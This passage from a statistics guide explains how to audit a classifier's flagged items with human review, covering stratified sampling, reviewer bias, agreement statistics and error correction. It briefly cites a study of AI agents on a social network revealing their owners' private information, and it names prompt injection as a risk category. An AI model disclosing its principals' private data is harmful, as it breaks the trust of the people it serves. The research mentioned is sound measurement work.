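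The model's rating matched the human one for 99% of the zeros, 83% of the ones, 93% of the twos and 94% of the threes. If the sample was spread evenly across the four ratings, each percentage comes from about 96 pairs, and the margin of error for the 83% is about 7.5 points. Estimating each percentage to within 5 points could take up to 385 pairs per rating, or 1,540 in all.

Nearly all the incorrect ratings of 1 should have been 0, so Clavié and colleagues released a stricter version of their benchmark that leaves out every clip rated 1. Their average of 92% weights the four ratings equally, so it would match the share of correct ratings among all 128,000 pairs only if the ratings were equally common or equally accurate.

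### Sampling by confidence level

If the model gives confidence levels, the researcher can treat each level as a stratum and sample it separately. Suppose the flagged flood images divide as follows, and reviewers check 100 from each level.

| Confidence | Flagged | Share of flagged set | Reviewed | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,500 | 75% | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Medium | 500 | 25% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

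Adding up the reviews gives 150 confirmed out of 200, or 75%. This is too low because medium-confidence images make up half the sample but only a quarter of the flagged set. Weighting each stratum's precision by its share of the flagged set gives the correct estimate: 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55% = 85%. That is 1,425 plus 275, or 1,700 of the 2,000 flagged images.

The interval is computed with the same weights. For each stratum, the researcher squares its share, multiplies by p̂(1 − p̂) and divides by the number reviewed. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these results. Here it is about 2.1 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 81% to 89%. That is a little narrower than the interval from a simple random sample of 200, because the two strata differ so much in precision.

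Choi and colleagues point out that the calculation works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because the random sampling and the weights make the estimate valid. Poorly chosen groups don't make the estimate invalid, but they may not make it more precise either.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a text-only study of how often agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reveal private information about their owners. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, read 44,588 posts and flagged 9,601 of them, 6,220 with high confidence and 3,381 with medium. The researchers then sampled 600 flagged posts by confidence level, keeping roughly the same proportions of high and medium.

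| Confidence | Flagged | Reviewed | Confirmed | Precision | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,220 | 376 | 331 | 88.0% | 84% to 91% |
| Medium | 3,381 | 224 | 132 | 58.9% | 52% to 65% |
| Both | 9,601 | 600 | 463 | 77.2% | |

Medium-confidence posts make up 37% of the sample and 35% of the flagged set. Weighting by the true shares therefore raises overall precision only slightly, from 77.2% to 77.8%. A team that samples in proportion can report the unweighted percentage with little risk.

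The difference between the strata mattered more to Luo and colleagues, who kept only the high-confidence posts for their main analysis. This raised precision to 88%. But if 58.9% of the 3,381 medium-confidence posts were real disclosures, it also excluded about 2,000 real disclosures, more than a quarter of all those the model had flagged. Precision doesn't measure that loss. Excluding these posts suited the researchers' aim of a conservative estimate, but it would be a poor choice for a team that wanted to find as many disclosures as possible.

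The best way to divide reviews between strata depends on the sizes of the strata. In the flood example, equal samples work well because the medium-confidence stratum is fairly large and its items are hard to predict. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a text-only exam, where the confidence levels were very unequal in size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points with equal samples and 2.46 with proportional samples. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8, so equal allocation was worse than not stratifying. Proportional allocation is the safer default, perhaps with a few extra reviews in any stratum that would otherwise get almost none.

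### Items from the same source

One account may post ten pictures of the same flooded underpass, and the model will probably get all ten right or all ten wrong. Whether this affects the interval depends on how the researcher draws the sample and what the precision figure is for. If they draw individual images at random from the full list, the formulas above hold for that list, however many images each account posted.

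The interval has to be wider if the researcher first draws accounts and then reviews several images from each. It also has to be wider if the figure should apply beyond the list, for example to next month's posts from other accounts. A common estimate of the effect is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items reviewed per account. The correlation ρ measures how similar results within an account are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would provide the same information.

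Suppose the 200 reviewed images come from 40 accounts, five from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 images give about as much information as 91 independent ones. If reviewers confirm 85% of the flags, the Wilson interval widens from 79%–89% to about 76%–91%. If each account's images were either all correctly flagged or all wrongly flagged, the sample would give only as much information as 40 independent images.

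Researchers rarely know ρ in advance. They can instead use a bootstrap, in which a computer draws thousands of new samples of whole accounts at random from the original sample, with repeats allowed, and calculates precision for each. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% interval. They can also review one item per account, but a prolific account then counts no more than an occasional one.

Changing the unit of analysis also works. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) asked vision-language models many related questions about each generated problem, counted a problem as correct only if every answer was correct, and based its intervals on 400 problems of each size. Treating all 16,000 related questions in one of its tests as independent would have made the intervals far too narrow. However, this measure is stricter than scoring each question separately. For flagged videos, a researcher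 could similarly count whole videos instead of the separate scenes flagged in them.

### What a pooled figure hides

A single precision figure can combine a category with high precision and one with low precision. If a model flags 900 items in one category with 93% precision and 100 in another with 13%, the pooled precision is 85%, the same as for the flood images. Anyone who relied on that figure when using the second category would be working mostly with false positives.

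Those two percentages come from a real classifier, described in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026). Three text-only models voted on how to sort 6,639 reports of AI incidents into 20 categories of security risk. Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model. Precision was 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that AI systems use to look up text. Four of the 20 categories had precision below 50%.

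The definitions explain much of the difference. The models often confused the vector category with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Another weak category, the exposure of hidden instructions, had a precision of 31%. Attackers often expose a model's hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection, so many incidents fit both categories.

The precision figures for some categories rest on very little evidence. The researchers made 323 checks by hand to measure precision, an average of about 16 per category, and supplemented them with judgements from a larger labelled set. One category had a single check, which found the label wrong. Its published precision of 33% comes mainly from the starting assumption that every value from 0% to 100% was equally likely. That assumption alone gives an estimate of 50%, and the one wrong label lowered it to 33%. The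 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%.

All 323 checks came from technical security reports, and none from the 342 reports of wider harms, which read more like news stories. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge this and assume a very uncertain precision for the harm reports. A larger sample of security reports would not have reduced this uncertainty, because the harm reports are a different kind of text.

Small samples also make it hard to rank categories by precision. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), another text-only study, used fixed rules to classify models' replies and checked a sample of the flagged ones. One rule was right in 21 of 26 cases (81%, Wilson interval 62% to 91%), another in 10 of 12 (83%, 55% to 95%) and a third in 5 of 7 (71%, 36% to 92%). The intervals overlap too much to tell which of the three rules is most precise.

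Fifty reviews per category would give a margin of error of about 10 points at 85% precision. That is enough to distinguish a category at 93% from one at 13%, but not from one at 85%. A team with many categories and a small budget can merge similar categories before sampling or review only those its conclusions depend on.

### Using a second model to reduce the reviews

Human reviews are expensive, so several researchers have asked whether another model's ratings can replace some of them. The classifier's own label is "yes" for every flagged item, so the extra information has to come from something that varies among those items, such as a confidence score or a second model's rating.

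Kim proposes a design in which a model rates every item and people review a random part. The paper is mainly about text, but the mathematics applies to images as well. The researcher uses the model's ratings to predict the human judgement for each item, and then corrects the predictions with the reviews:

estimate = average prediction over all items + average of (human judgement − prediction) over the reviewed items

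The second term removes any consistent bias in the predictions. If the second model's predictions are too high on average, the reviews show by how much. Because the researcher chose the reviewed items at random, the estimate is valid even when the predictions are poor, though good predictions make it more precise.

The number of human reviews needed follows from Kim's variance formula:

n = N(1 − R²) / ( N/n* − R² )

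Here N is the number of items the model rates and n* is the number of human reviews the researcher would need without the model. R² measures how well the ratings predict human judgements, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In Kim's worked example, the researcher wants the precision of 200 human reviews, R² is 0.7 and the model rates 2,000 items, so the researcher needs only 65 human reviews. More model ratings would help very little, since even an unlimited number would still require 60 human reviews.

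The reduction in reviews depends on whether an R² of 0.7 is realistic. Choi and colleagues had models judge each other's answers to multimodal exam questions, and GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of the correct answers but also 40.2% of the wrong ones. If a second model performed like that on the flood images, R² would be about 0.14, and the researcher would still need 174 reviews to match the precision of 200 reviews without the model. Exam questions differ from flood images, so a team would have to measure R² on its own data.

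The researcher also has to turn the second model's verdicts into predictions before using them. With a model like the one just described, treating the raw verdicts as human judgements would make the estimate less precise than one based on the reviews alone.

Choi and colleagues studied a more ambitious approach, in which people label items only to measure the second model's error rates. The researcher then estimates accuracy from that model's verdicts, correcting for those error rates. They compared 56 pairings of models on text-only questions and 56 on multimodal ones. Even under ideal conditions, the approach reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of the text-only pairings and none of the multimodal ones.

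A second model that usually agrees with people can still be of little use here. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgements of GPT-5.5's text-only answers, yet using those judgements would have needed four times as many human labels as a direct review. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly everything. A flagged set with 85% precision has the same problem, because a second model that accepts every image is right 85% of the time but identifies none of the false positives.

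Kim's design is less risky because the estimate is still based on human judgements. It can also direct more reviews to the strata where the model predicts those judgements poorly, although this saved at most about 13% of the reviews in Kim's examples. The main danger is that a small pilot may overestimate R², which would leave the team with too few reviews, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

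## How people judge the flagged items

A confidence interval for precision accounts for random sampling error, but it is calculated as if every human judgement were correct. Reviewers make mistakes, and a larger sample doesn't correct the ones they make consistently. The written rules they follow and the choice of items to review a second time can each change measured precision by 10 percentage points or more.

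### The codebook and the reviewers

Reviewers assign labels using a codebook, a set of written definitions. For the invented flood images, it has to specify whether a canal, a flooded car park or a merely wet road counts as a flood, preferably with a picture of each. The codebook should also match the prompt. If the prompt includes flooded car parks but the codebook excludes them, reviewers will count false positives where the model followed its instructions.

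The rule for what counts as an object can change the results considerably. In *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines*, Yen (2026) had a multimodal model name the objects in 5,000 photographs and a second program draw a box around each object. Of the 27,273 boxes, 12,139 did not match any box in COCO, a standard collection in which people have outlined objects from 80 categories. Yen examined 296 of these apparent errors and estimated that 73% of the 12,139 were real objects for which COCO has no box. That estimate counts stretches of sky, wall and field as objects, and excluding them lowers it to 63%.

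Practice items show whether reviewers apply the rules as written. In a later round of Yen's review, the instructions excluded sky and walls, but one annotator marked seven of eight such boxes as objects. That person's labels would have put the share at 83%. Yen recruited a replacement only after seeing this figure, which may have influenced the decision. A practice round with a pass mark fixed in advance avoids this problem.

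Reviewers also need to see the evidence. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) checked a text-only classifier that flags a language model's attempts to call an outside program. The first annotator saw only the first 2,400 characters of each text, which in one case left out the attempt. A second annotator read the full texts. The two agreed on 61 of the 62 items they saw in identical form, but disagreed on 11 of the other 35. Long texts are also harder to judge, so the cut may not explain all 11 disagreements.

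Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, so reviewers should see the whole post even if the model saw only part of it. A reviewer who sees only eight still frames of a video and hears no sound may misjudge whether it belongs.

The answer form needs an "unclear" option, because people who are unsure but must choose yes or no will guess, and nobody can separate the guesses from the firm answers later. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) asked a volunteer whether the labels in two sets of test images were right. The volunteer answered "unclear" for 126 of 450 items, or 28%. In one set, ImageNet-A, the volunteer marked 60 of the 200 sampled labels as unclear and 14 of the other 140 (10%) as wrong. The share of wrong labels among all 200 would be 7% if every unclear label were right and 37% if every one were wrong.

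### Leading questions and visible verdicts

A simple way to review a flagged image is to show it with the model's label and ask whether the label is right. This can go wrong when reviewers don't know the other possible labels, as was the case for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its creators searched the web for each category name, then asked people to pick out the results that contained the object. They didn't tell these annotators what the other categories were, so the annotators couldn't judge whether another category fit better.

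In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues repeated this task on 10,000 of the images but also asked about other plausible labels. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. They often accepted several labels even when the image contained a single object. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a person asked whether a small terrier is one particular breed has little reason to answer no.

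Tsipras and colleagues then had annotators choose the main object's label from several candidates, and the annotators settled on far fewer labels. Part of that drop came from the instruction to pick only one label per object, but comparing candidates still forces annotators to consider the alternatives. For the flood images, reviewers could choose between "flooded street", "river or canal", "wet street" and "none of these", and the researcher could compare their choice with the model's.

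Reviewers who see the model's verdict can also accept its mistakes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong ones. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people favourable to it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

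These participants checked numbers, not image labels, but many review forms have the same flaw. Answering "yes" takes one click, while answering "no" opens a box where the reviewer has to explain the error. This makes doubtful items easier to confirm than to reject, which raises measured precision. To avoid this, reviewers can give all their yes/no answers first and sort the confirmed errors later.

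### Hiding the model's verdict

In blind annotation, reviewers don't see the model's labels. Reviewers who know that a sample contains only flagged items know every label even if the labels are hidden, so researchers can mix in unflagged items in random order. Wang and Sang's 98 texts included 58 that the classifier had not flagged, and Fontana and colleagues gave three people equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations about Grok.

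The unflagged items shown to reviewers have to be plausible as flagged ones. In the flood example, most of the 98,000 unflagged images would show pets, meals and faces, so reviewers could recognise a flagged image by the water in it. To make this harder, the researcher can add near misses such as rivers and rainy streets. Unflagged items don't count towards precision, and hand-picked near misses can't be used to estimate how many floods the model missed.

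Yen tested whether hiding the model's label from annotators changes the result. Two new annotators reviewed 100 boxes from the earlier review, mixed with 100 control boxes whose correct answers Yen already knew. They could not see the model's labels or COCO's boxes. The table gives the estimated share of the 12,139 apparent errors that were valid.

| Who judged | Model's label | Sky and walls count | Valid |
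|---|---|---|---|
| Yen, 296 boxes | Visible | Yes | 73% |
| Yen, 296 boxes | Visible | No | 63% |
| First new annotator, 100 boxes | Hidden | No | 75% |
| Second new annotator, 100 boxes | Hidden | No | 64% |

Under the same rule about sky and walls, the share of boxes judged valid was no lower with the label hidden, so there is no sign that seeing the label made Yen too generous. The two new annotators differed by about 11 points, more than the second of them differed from Yen. But hiding the label also made the question easier, because the new annotators judged only whether a box enclosed one object, while Yen had judged whether it enclosed the object in the model's label. The new annotators also described what they saw, and two text-only models classified these descriptions as matching the label for 79% to 93% of the valid boxes. Some of the "valid" boxes may therefore contain something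 other than the labelled object.

Mixing in unflagged items also changes how often reviewers meet a true case, which can shift their judgement. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer partway through, people began to call purple dots blue, even when they were told to be consistent and paid for it. People also broadened what they counted as a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when these became rare. In another experiment, blue dots became more common, and people became stricter about what they called blue.

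If this carries over, reviewers will reject more borderline items when 85% of the flagged set is correct than when little of it is. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cite a large body of work, mostly on visual search, that found the opposite effect, with people becoming less willing to report a target when targets are rare. Nobody can therefore predict which way judgements will shift in a given review. Shuffling the items at least keeps the mix steady, whereas a reviewer who works through all the high-confidence items before the medium ones sees the kind of change in the mix that shifted judgements in these experiments.

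### Second judgements and adjudication

Two people should judge each item independently. If they disagree, an adjudicator decides, ideally without seeing their answers or the model's. If the budget doesn't allow two judgements for every item, a second person can judge a random part of the sample, which is enough to estimate how often reviewers disagree.

Which items reviewers reopen matters as much as who adjudicates them. Wang and Sang's first annotator confirmed 28 of the 40 texts that the classifier had flagged, a precision of 70%. The annotator and the classifier disagreed on 13 texts in the whole set. For these, the researchers showed the annotator only the passage that had triggered the classifier. The annotator then changed 10 of the 13 judgements to agree with the classifier, which raised precision to 95%.

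This procedure could not have lowered precision, because the researchers rechecked only the items on which the annotator had disagreed with the classifier. They did not recheck items on which the two agreed, even though both could have been wrong. Wang and Sang noticed this and started over with a second annotator. They decided in advance that a third person would judge every text on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree. The third person judged 15 texts and disagreed with the classifier on six.

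| Labels used | Confirmed, of 40 flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 28 | 70% |
| First annotator, after rejudging disputed texts | 38 | 95% |
| Second annotator | 39 | 97.5% |
| Both annotators, with a third person settling disagreements | 36 | 90% |

All four figures describe the same 40 texts, so sampling error can't explain the differences. The first annotator had made mistakes, mostly by stopping after a block of code near the top, so 70% was too low. But rejudging only the disputed texts gave a figure five points above the final one.

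In a review of flagged images, the simplest rule is to send an item to the adjudicator whenever the two reviewers disagree, whatever the model's answer. The adjudicator can also judge a random sample of the items the reviewers agreed on, because two people with the same codebook can make the same mistake.

### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers usually report how often the two reviewers agreed, often with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

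κ = ( p_o − p_e ) / ( 1 − p_e )

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share expected if each reviewer kept their own proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them to items at random.

Chance agreement is high when nearly every answer is the same. Two reviewers who each confirm 85% of the flagged images at random will agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of them. If they actually agree on 89%, kappa is (0.89 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.57. Yen's two new annotators got these results on the 100 boxes from the earlier review, nearly all of which were valid. On all 200 boxes, including 50 controls that Yen had deliberately misplaced or shrunk, they agreed on 92% and kappa was 0.82.

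Kappa values from sets with different proportions of true cases are therefore hard to compare. The annotators in Saffari and Pierri's TikTok audit agreed on 80.3% of the videos, nine points fewer than Yen's, yet their kappa of 0.54 was almost the same as Yen's. About a third of the TikTok videos were harmful, so chance agreement was lower. A low kappa on a flagged set with high precision doesn't by itself mean that the reviewers did poor work. If a paper reports how many items received yes/yes, yes/no, no/yes and no/no answers, readers can calculate any agreement statistic.

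High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers judged the items correctly either. Guo's volunteer unknowingly judged some items twice and gave the same answer on all 12 that received a firm answer both times, but also accepted 4 of 14 labels known to be wrong. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can also overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same AI suggestion, since it may bias them all in the same way.

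### Correcting for known errors

If the researcher knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, a formula can correct the precision estimate. Choi and colleagues derive it for people who check a model's answers. Let θ be the true precision, s the share of correct flags that reviewers confirm, and α the share of false positives that they wrongly confirm. The share of all flagged items that reviewers confirm, r, is then:

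r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

The first term counts the correct flags that they confirm, and the second counts the false positives that they let through. Solving for θ gives:

θ = ( r − α ) / ( s − α )

Suppose a classifier flags 200 images as showing flooded streets, and reviewers confirm 170 of them, or 85%. Suppose also that reviewers confirm 98% of the flagged images that do show flooded streets and 40% of those that don't. The corrected precision is then (0.85 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40), or about 78%. Among 1,000 flagged images, 776 would show flooded streets. Reviewers would confirm about 760 of those and 90 of the other 224, for a total of 850, which matches the observed 85%.

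Lenient reviewers inflate measured precision most when true precision is low. With the same reviewers and a true precision of 95%, the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out, and measured precision is also about 95%. At a true precision of 30%, the reviewers would confirm 57% of the flags.

The correction also widens the interval, because dividing by s − α magnifies the sampling error. For the 200 flood images, the margin of error grows from about 5 points to 8.5. Estimating s and α adds further error. If each estimate comes from 50 control items of known truth, the margin is about 11 points. Even if reviewers judged all 2,000 flagged images, a margin of about 7 points would remain, which more control items would reduce.

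Guo's study tested its volunteer's judgment by including, among the 450 items, 30 ImageNet images on which two earlier relabelling projects agreed. Guo showed half of them with the right label and half with a wrong one. The volunteer gave a firm answer for 29, accepting every right label and 4 of the 14 wrong ones. Tsipras and colleagues would predict this pattern, because Guo showed each image with a label and asked whether it was right.

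Guo used these error rates to correct the results for part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. The volunteer gave a firm answer for 143 images and judged 41% of their labels wrong. Because the volunteer caught only 10 of the 14 wrong labels in the control items, Guo divided 41% by 10/14 to get a corrected estimate of 57% wrong, leaving 43% right. With so few control items, the range for wrong labels is very wide, from 40% to 90%.

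The controls may also have been too easy. The volunteer found only one of the 30 unclear, compared with 57 of the 200 images from ImageNet-Hard, many of them sketches. If the volunteer missed more wrong labels among the harder images, even 57% is too low. Control items should look like the flagged ones and appear among them unmarked.

When reviewers are careful, correcting for their errors changes the estimates little. Yen's new annotators accepted 96% of the valid control boxes and 2% to 6% of the invalid ones. Correcting for these errors raised their estimates from 75% to 77% and from 64% to 66%. Choi and colleagues note that a single judgement per item generally can't determine the true precision if nobody has measured the reviewers' error rates. In that case, a team needs repeated judgements or expert adjudication.

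### When the reference label is wrong

Many researchers score the model against labels that other people made earlier instead of collecting new judgements. If such a label is wrong, a correct answer from the model counts as an error. When Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images, the original label was wrong for 9.6% of them, and another 4.3% showed nothing from any ImageNet category. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the best specialised classifier stayed at 90%. Part of GPT-4o's gain comes from a scoring rule that accepts any answer for the 4.3% of images that fit no category.

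The new labels also contained errors. Annotators rechecked 2,972 images where the new label contradicted the old one. They saw four unattributed suggestions in random order: the old label, the new label and the answers of two models, one of them GPT-4o. Among images with a single new label that GPT-4o had contradicted, the annotators discarded the new label entirely in about half the cases. These were some of the hardest images, so the figure is a poor guide to the relabelling as a whole. But even trained annotators who discussed difficult cases in a group chat made many mistakes on them.

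Wrong reference labels are much more common among a model's apparent errors than in the whole collection. Suppose 5% of 1,000 yes/no labels are wrong, and the model is right 95% of the time whether or not the label is. The model will mistakenly contradict about 48 right labels and correctly contradict about 48 wrong ones, so half of its apparent errors are errors in the labels. Guo found that about 11% of all ImageNet labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among images where all 66 tested classifiers disagreed with the label.

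In Yen's study, the main problem was incomplete reference labels. COCO's 80 categories include people but not helmets, so a correct box around a helmet counts as an error. Yen sampled 200 boxes that overlapped nothing in COCO and judged 151 (75.5%) valid. Of 96 boxes that overlapped only an object with a different name, 88 were valid. Counting such valid boxes as correct would raise the pipeline's precision from 55.5% to about 88%. Almost 40% of the apparent errors matched a box in LVIS, a collection with many more categories, which supports part of this result without new human judgements.

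Yen estimates that about two thirds to just over three quarters of all the apparent errors are valid, based on the annotators who didn't see the label. A team that scores its model against an existing collection should check a sample of the apparent false positives before it reports precision, because errors in such collections often make a model look worse than it is. Leading questions in a new review have the opposite effect.

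### Categories with no single right answer

Reviewers who adjudicate flagged items assume that one answer is right. That is reasonable when they are deciding whether a street is flooded, but less so when they are deciding whether a meme is hateful or a picture is sexualised. In VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images, ten people answer each question and the most common answer becomes the official one. For 19% of the 50,000 questions in Guo's sample, fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer. The share was 66% among the questions that all six tested models failed. Many of those failures may be due more to disagreement about the answer than to weak models.

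For such categories, a team can calculate precision under more than one rule. In Yen's review with the labels visible, a second person judged the same 296 boxes. The share of valid boxes was 70% if both people had to accept a box and 77.5% if one was enough. With more reviewers, a paper can report what share of them confirmed each item, so readers can see how many flags are contested.

The choice of reviewers also matters. If AI sceptics and enthusiasts judge an AI's suggestions differently even when the right answer is a number in a table, they may well also differ when judging hate or humour. Two reviewers from one research group may agree closely because they share a view that other people would dispute. Beck and colleagues recommend choosing a varied group of reviewers and measuring their relevant attitudes.

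### Material that reviewers should not open

Some flagged items are illegal to view or keep. In many countries it is a crime to possess sexual images of children, and a research purpose may be no defence. A team that studies sexualised images needs legal advice before it downloads anything. It also needs a procedure for setting suspected items aside unopened and reporting them to the authorised body. Software can compare an image's digital fingerprint with lists of known illegal images, but a newly generated image won't be on any list.

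The withheld items still belong to the flagged set, so the team should report how many there are and give the range of possible precision values, as it would for posts that have disappeared. If an authorised organisation can judge the withheld items and report only how many it confirms, the team can narrow this range without seeing the items.

Lawful material can also harm the people who look at it. Teams can show images small, blurred or in greyscale, mute the sound, keep sessions short, and let reviewers skip items or stop. Skipped items need the same treatment as withheld ones, because reviewers are more likely to skip the worst cases. Blurring may hide the detail that decides a case. Teams can test this by comparing error rates on some milder control items shown both blurred and clear.

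## Sorting false positives into kinds and acting on them

In the invented flood example, reviewers confirmed 170 of 200 flagged images and rejected 30. The measured precision is 85% whether those 30 show canals, wet roads or floods that a careless reviewer missed, but each problem needs a different response. Researchers therefore sort the rejected items into kinds before they change anything.

### From notes to counts

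The researcher collects the rejected items and writes a short note on each, such as "canal at normal level, cars parked beside it". Writing notes before choosing labels keeps the researcher from forcing items into preconceived kinds. For *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business and academic questions for multimodal models, four people wrote free-form notes on 150 wrong answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5-Pro then grouped the notes by type of mistake, and the team revised the groups into five kinds.

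Notes belong together if they describe the same mistake, even when the pictures have little else in common. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, added a description of the error to each question before a program grouped them, because questions alone tend to group by topic. It also compared failures at the edge of each group with the most similar questions that the model got right. With the flood images, a comparison like this might show that the model flags canals only when cars are parked alongside, which is a narrower fault than flagging canals in general.

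The researcher then defines each kind in a codebook, with an example and a rule for items that fit two kinds. The codebook for the 30 flood images might look like this.

| Kind | Definition | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Water in its usual place | A river, canal or harbour that has not overflowed | 9 |
| Flood without a street | A flooded field, garden, car park or building | 8 |
| Wet road | A shiny road with no standing water | 6 |
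| Not a photograph | A drawing or video game scene of a flood | 4 |
| Other | Anything else | 3 |

A second person uses the codebook to label the same 30 images without seeing the first person's labels. If the two people often disagree, they rewrite the definitions and try again before anyone reports the counts.

Some teams assign each false positive to one kind, while others allow several, in which case the counts can add up to more than the number of false positives. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, reports that 27% of the flagged emails in one category were false positives. One kind of error appeared in 12% of the flagged emails and another in 20%. These add up to 32%, so some emails had both.

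Recording how much harm each kind does is also useful. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026) describes a model that finds fraud in short videos and marks where it occurs. In 41% of the sampled errors, the model had named the right type of fraud but marked its start and end imprecisely. Those errors do little harm, because a human moderator would still find the right clip.

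### Building the codebook with a model's help

One person can write notes on 30 images in about an hour. For thousands of errors, researchers may have a model propose the kinds of error and then check its work. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reading, Not Thinking* to study why multimodal models often answer worse when they get a question as an image of text instead of typed text.

GPT-5.2 described each of 1,000 sampled wrong answers and either gave it an existing label or proposed a new one, which produced 415 labels. The model then compared further errors with these labels, while a person approved or rejected every new label, merger and change of wording. This continued until 50 errors in a row had needed no new label. An expert grouped the remaining labels into seven main kinds, such as calculation errors and faulty reasoning, plus a miscellaneous one.

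The stopping rule can miss uncommon kinds of error. If a kind makes up 2% of errors, a random sample of 50 errors has a 36% chance of including none of that kind.

To check the codebook, Sun and colleagues compared labels for a sample of 50 errors. The human labels matched GPT-5.2's in 75% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.57) and those of Claude, another model, in 82% (kappa 0.69). The people and both models agreed in 68%. The hardest distinction was between believing a wrong fact and reasoning badly from a right one. The study's claim that pictures of text leave a model's knowledge and reasoning intact relies on those two kinds of error. But neither kind's share of the errors changed much between typed text and pictures, so the claim would still hold if the two were merged.

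### How far to trust the counts

Thirty false positives are enough to suggest what causes the errors, but too few to measure precisely how common each cause is. Wet roads account for 6 of the 30, or 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 10% to 37%. Those 6 are 3% of the 200 reviewed images, which suggests about 60 wet-road false positives among the 2,000 flagged images, though anything from about 30 to 130 is plausible.

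The ranking of the kinds is uncertain too. If canals and wet roads were equally common among the false positives, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 would still occur about 60% of the time. A team that can fix only one kind should probably choose the easier one.

A kind of false positive may exist even if none appeared in the sample. If 5% of all false positives were photographs of swimming pools, a sample of 30 false positives would contain none about one time in five. The calculation that gives a lower bound on precision when reviewers find no errors also shows that an unseen kind could make up at most 9.5% of false positives. If the full flagged set contains about 300 false positives, that is 28 images.

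Halving the width of these intervals would mean reviewing about 800 flagged images. Reviewers would find false positives faster among low-confidence images, but the mix of kinds there may differ from the mix in the whole flagged set.

The share of one kind of false positive can also change when its count doesn't. If a new prompt removed all nine canal images and changed nothing else, wet roads would rise from 20% to 29% of false positives. Counting each kind per 100 flagged items reviewed is a better way to compare two versions of a classifier.

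Differences in the material can also mislead. Sun and colleagues found that calculation errors made up 16.7% of errors with pictures of text and 11.1% with typed text. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared the two forms of input within the same model and benchmark.

### Four sources of disagreement

The kinds describe what the rejected items look like. To choose a fix, the researcher also has to work out why the model and the reviewer disagreed.

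| Source | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misperceived the item | It takes a shiny road for standing water | Asked only to describe the image, it reports water that isn't there |
| The model applied the definition differently | It flags a flooded field, although the prompt says streets only | Its description is accurate, and the written definition clearly excludes the item |
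| The definition was unclear, or the prompt and codebook differed | It flags a flooded car park | Careful readers of the definition disagree too |
| The reviewer or the data pipeline erred | A reviewer overlooks the water, or a program attaches the verdict to the wrong image | A second look, or a check of the stored files, settles it |

Mistakes by reviewers and software are worth ruling out first, because changing the classifier won't fix them. For *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), people checked 150 sentences from models' image descriptions that conflicted with a reference text. Of these, 139 did conflict with the image, 3 were correct, and 8 were ambiguous or described something partly hidden. Reviewers' mistakes can follow a pattern. In the text-only study *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), researchers examined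 all 91 conversations on which most annotators disagreed with most models about the user's intent. Some annotators had put a conversation in a neighbouring category, although the task was to judge each category separately.

Disagreement among people is a good sign that a definition is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a text-only study, compared 13 models with human annotators. In the studies where annotators were fairly consistent, the models agreed with another person about 89% of the time on texts where two people had agreed, and 66% of the time where they had not. If the two reviewers of the flood images also disagree about the car parks, the problem is more likely to be the definition than the model.

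A model can also read an item correctly but apply a stricter standard than the reviewer. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports text-only tests in which models judged whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. In 50% to 81% of the false positives, depending on the method, the model had flagged an omission that the clinician considered inessential. Another model sorted these false positives, so the percentages are less certain than a human count would be.

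Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, turned this kind of diagnosis into a fixed procedure for text-only classifiers. A reviewer reads the written definition and asks whether it decides the case:

- If it clearly supports the human label, the model made the error.
- If it clearly supports the model's label, the human label is suspect.
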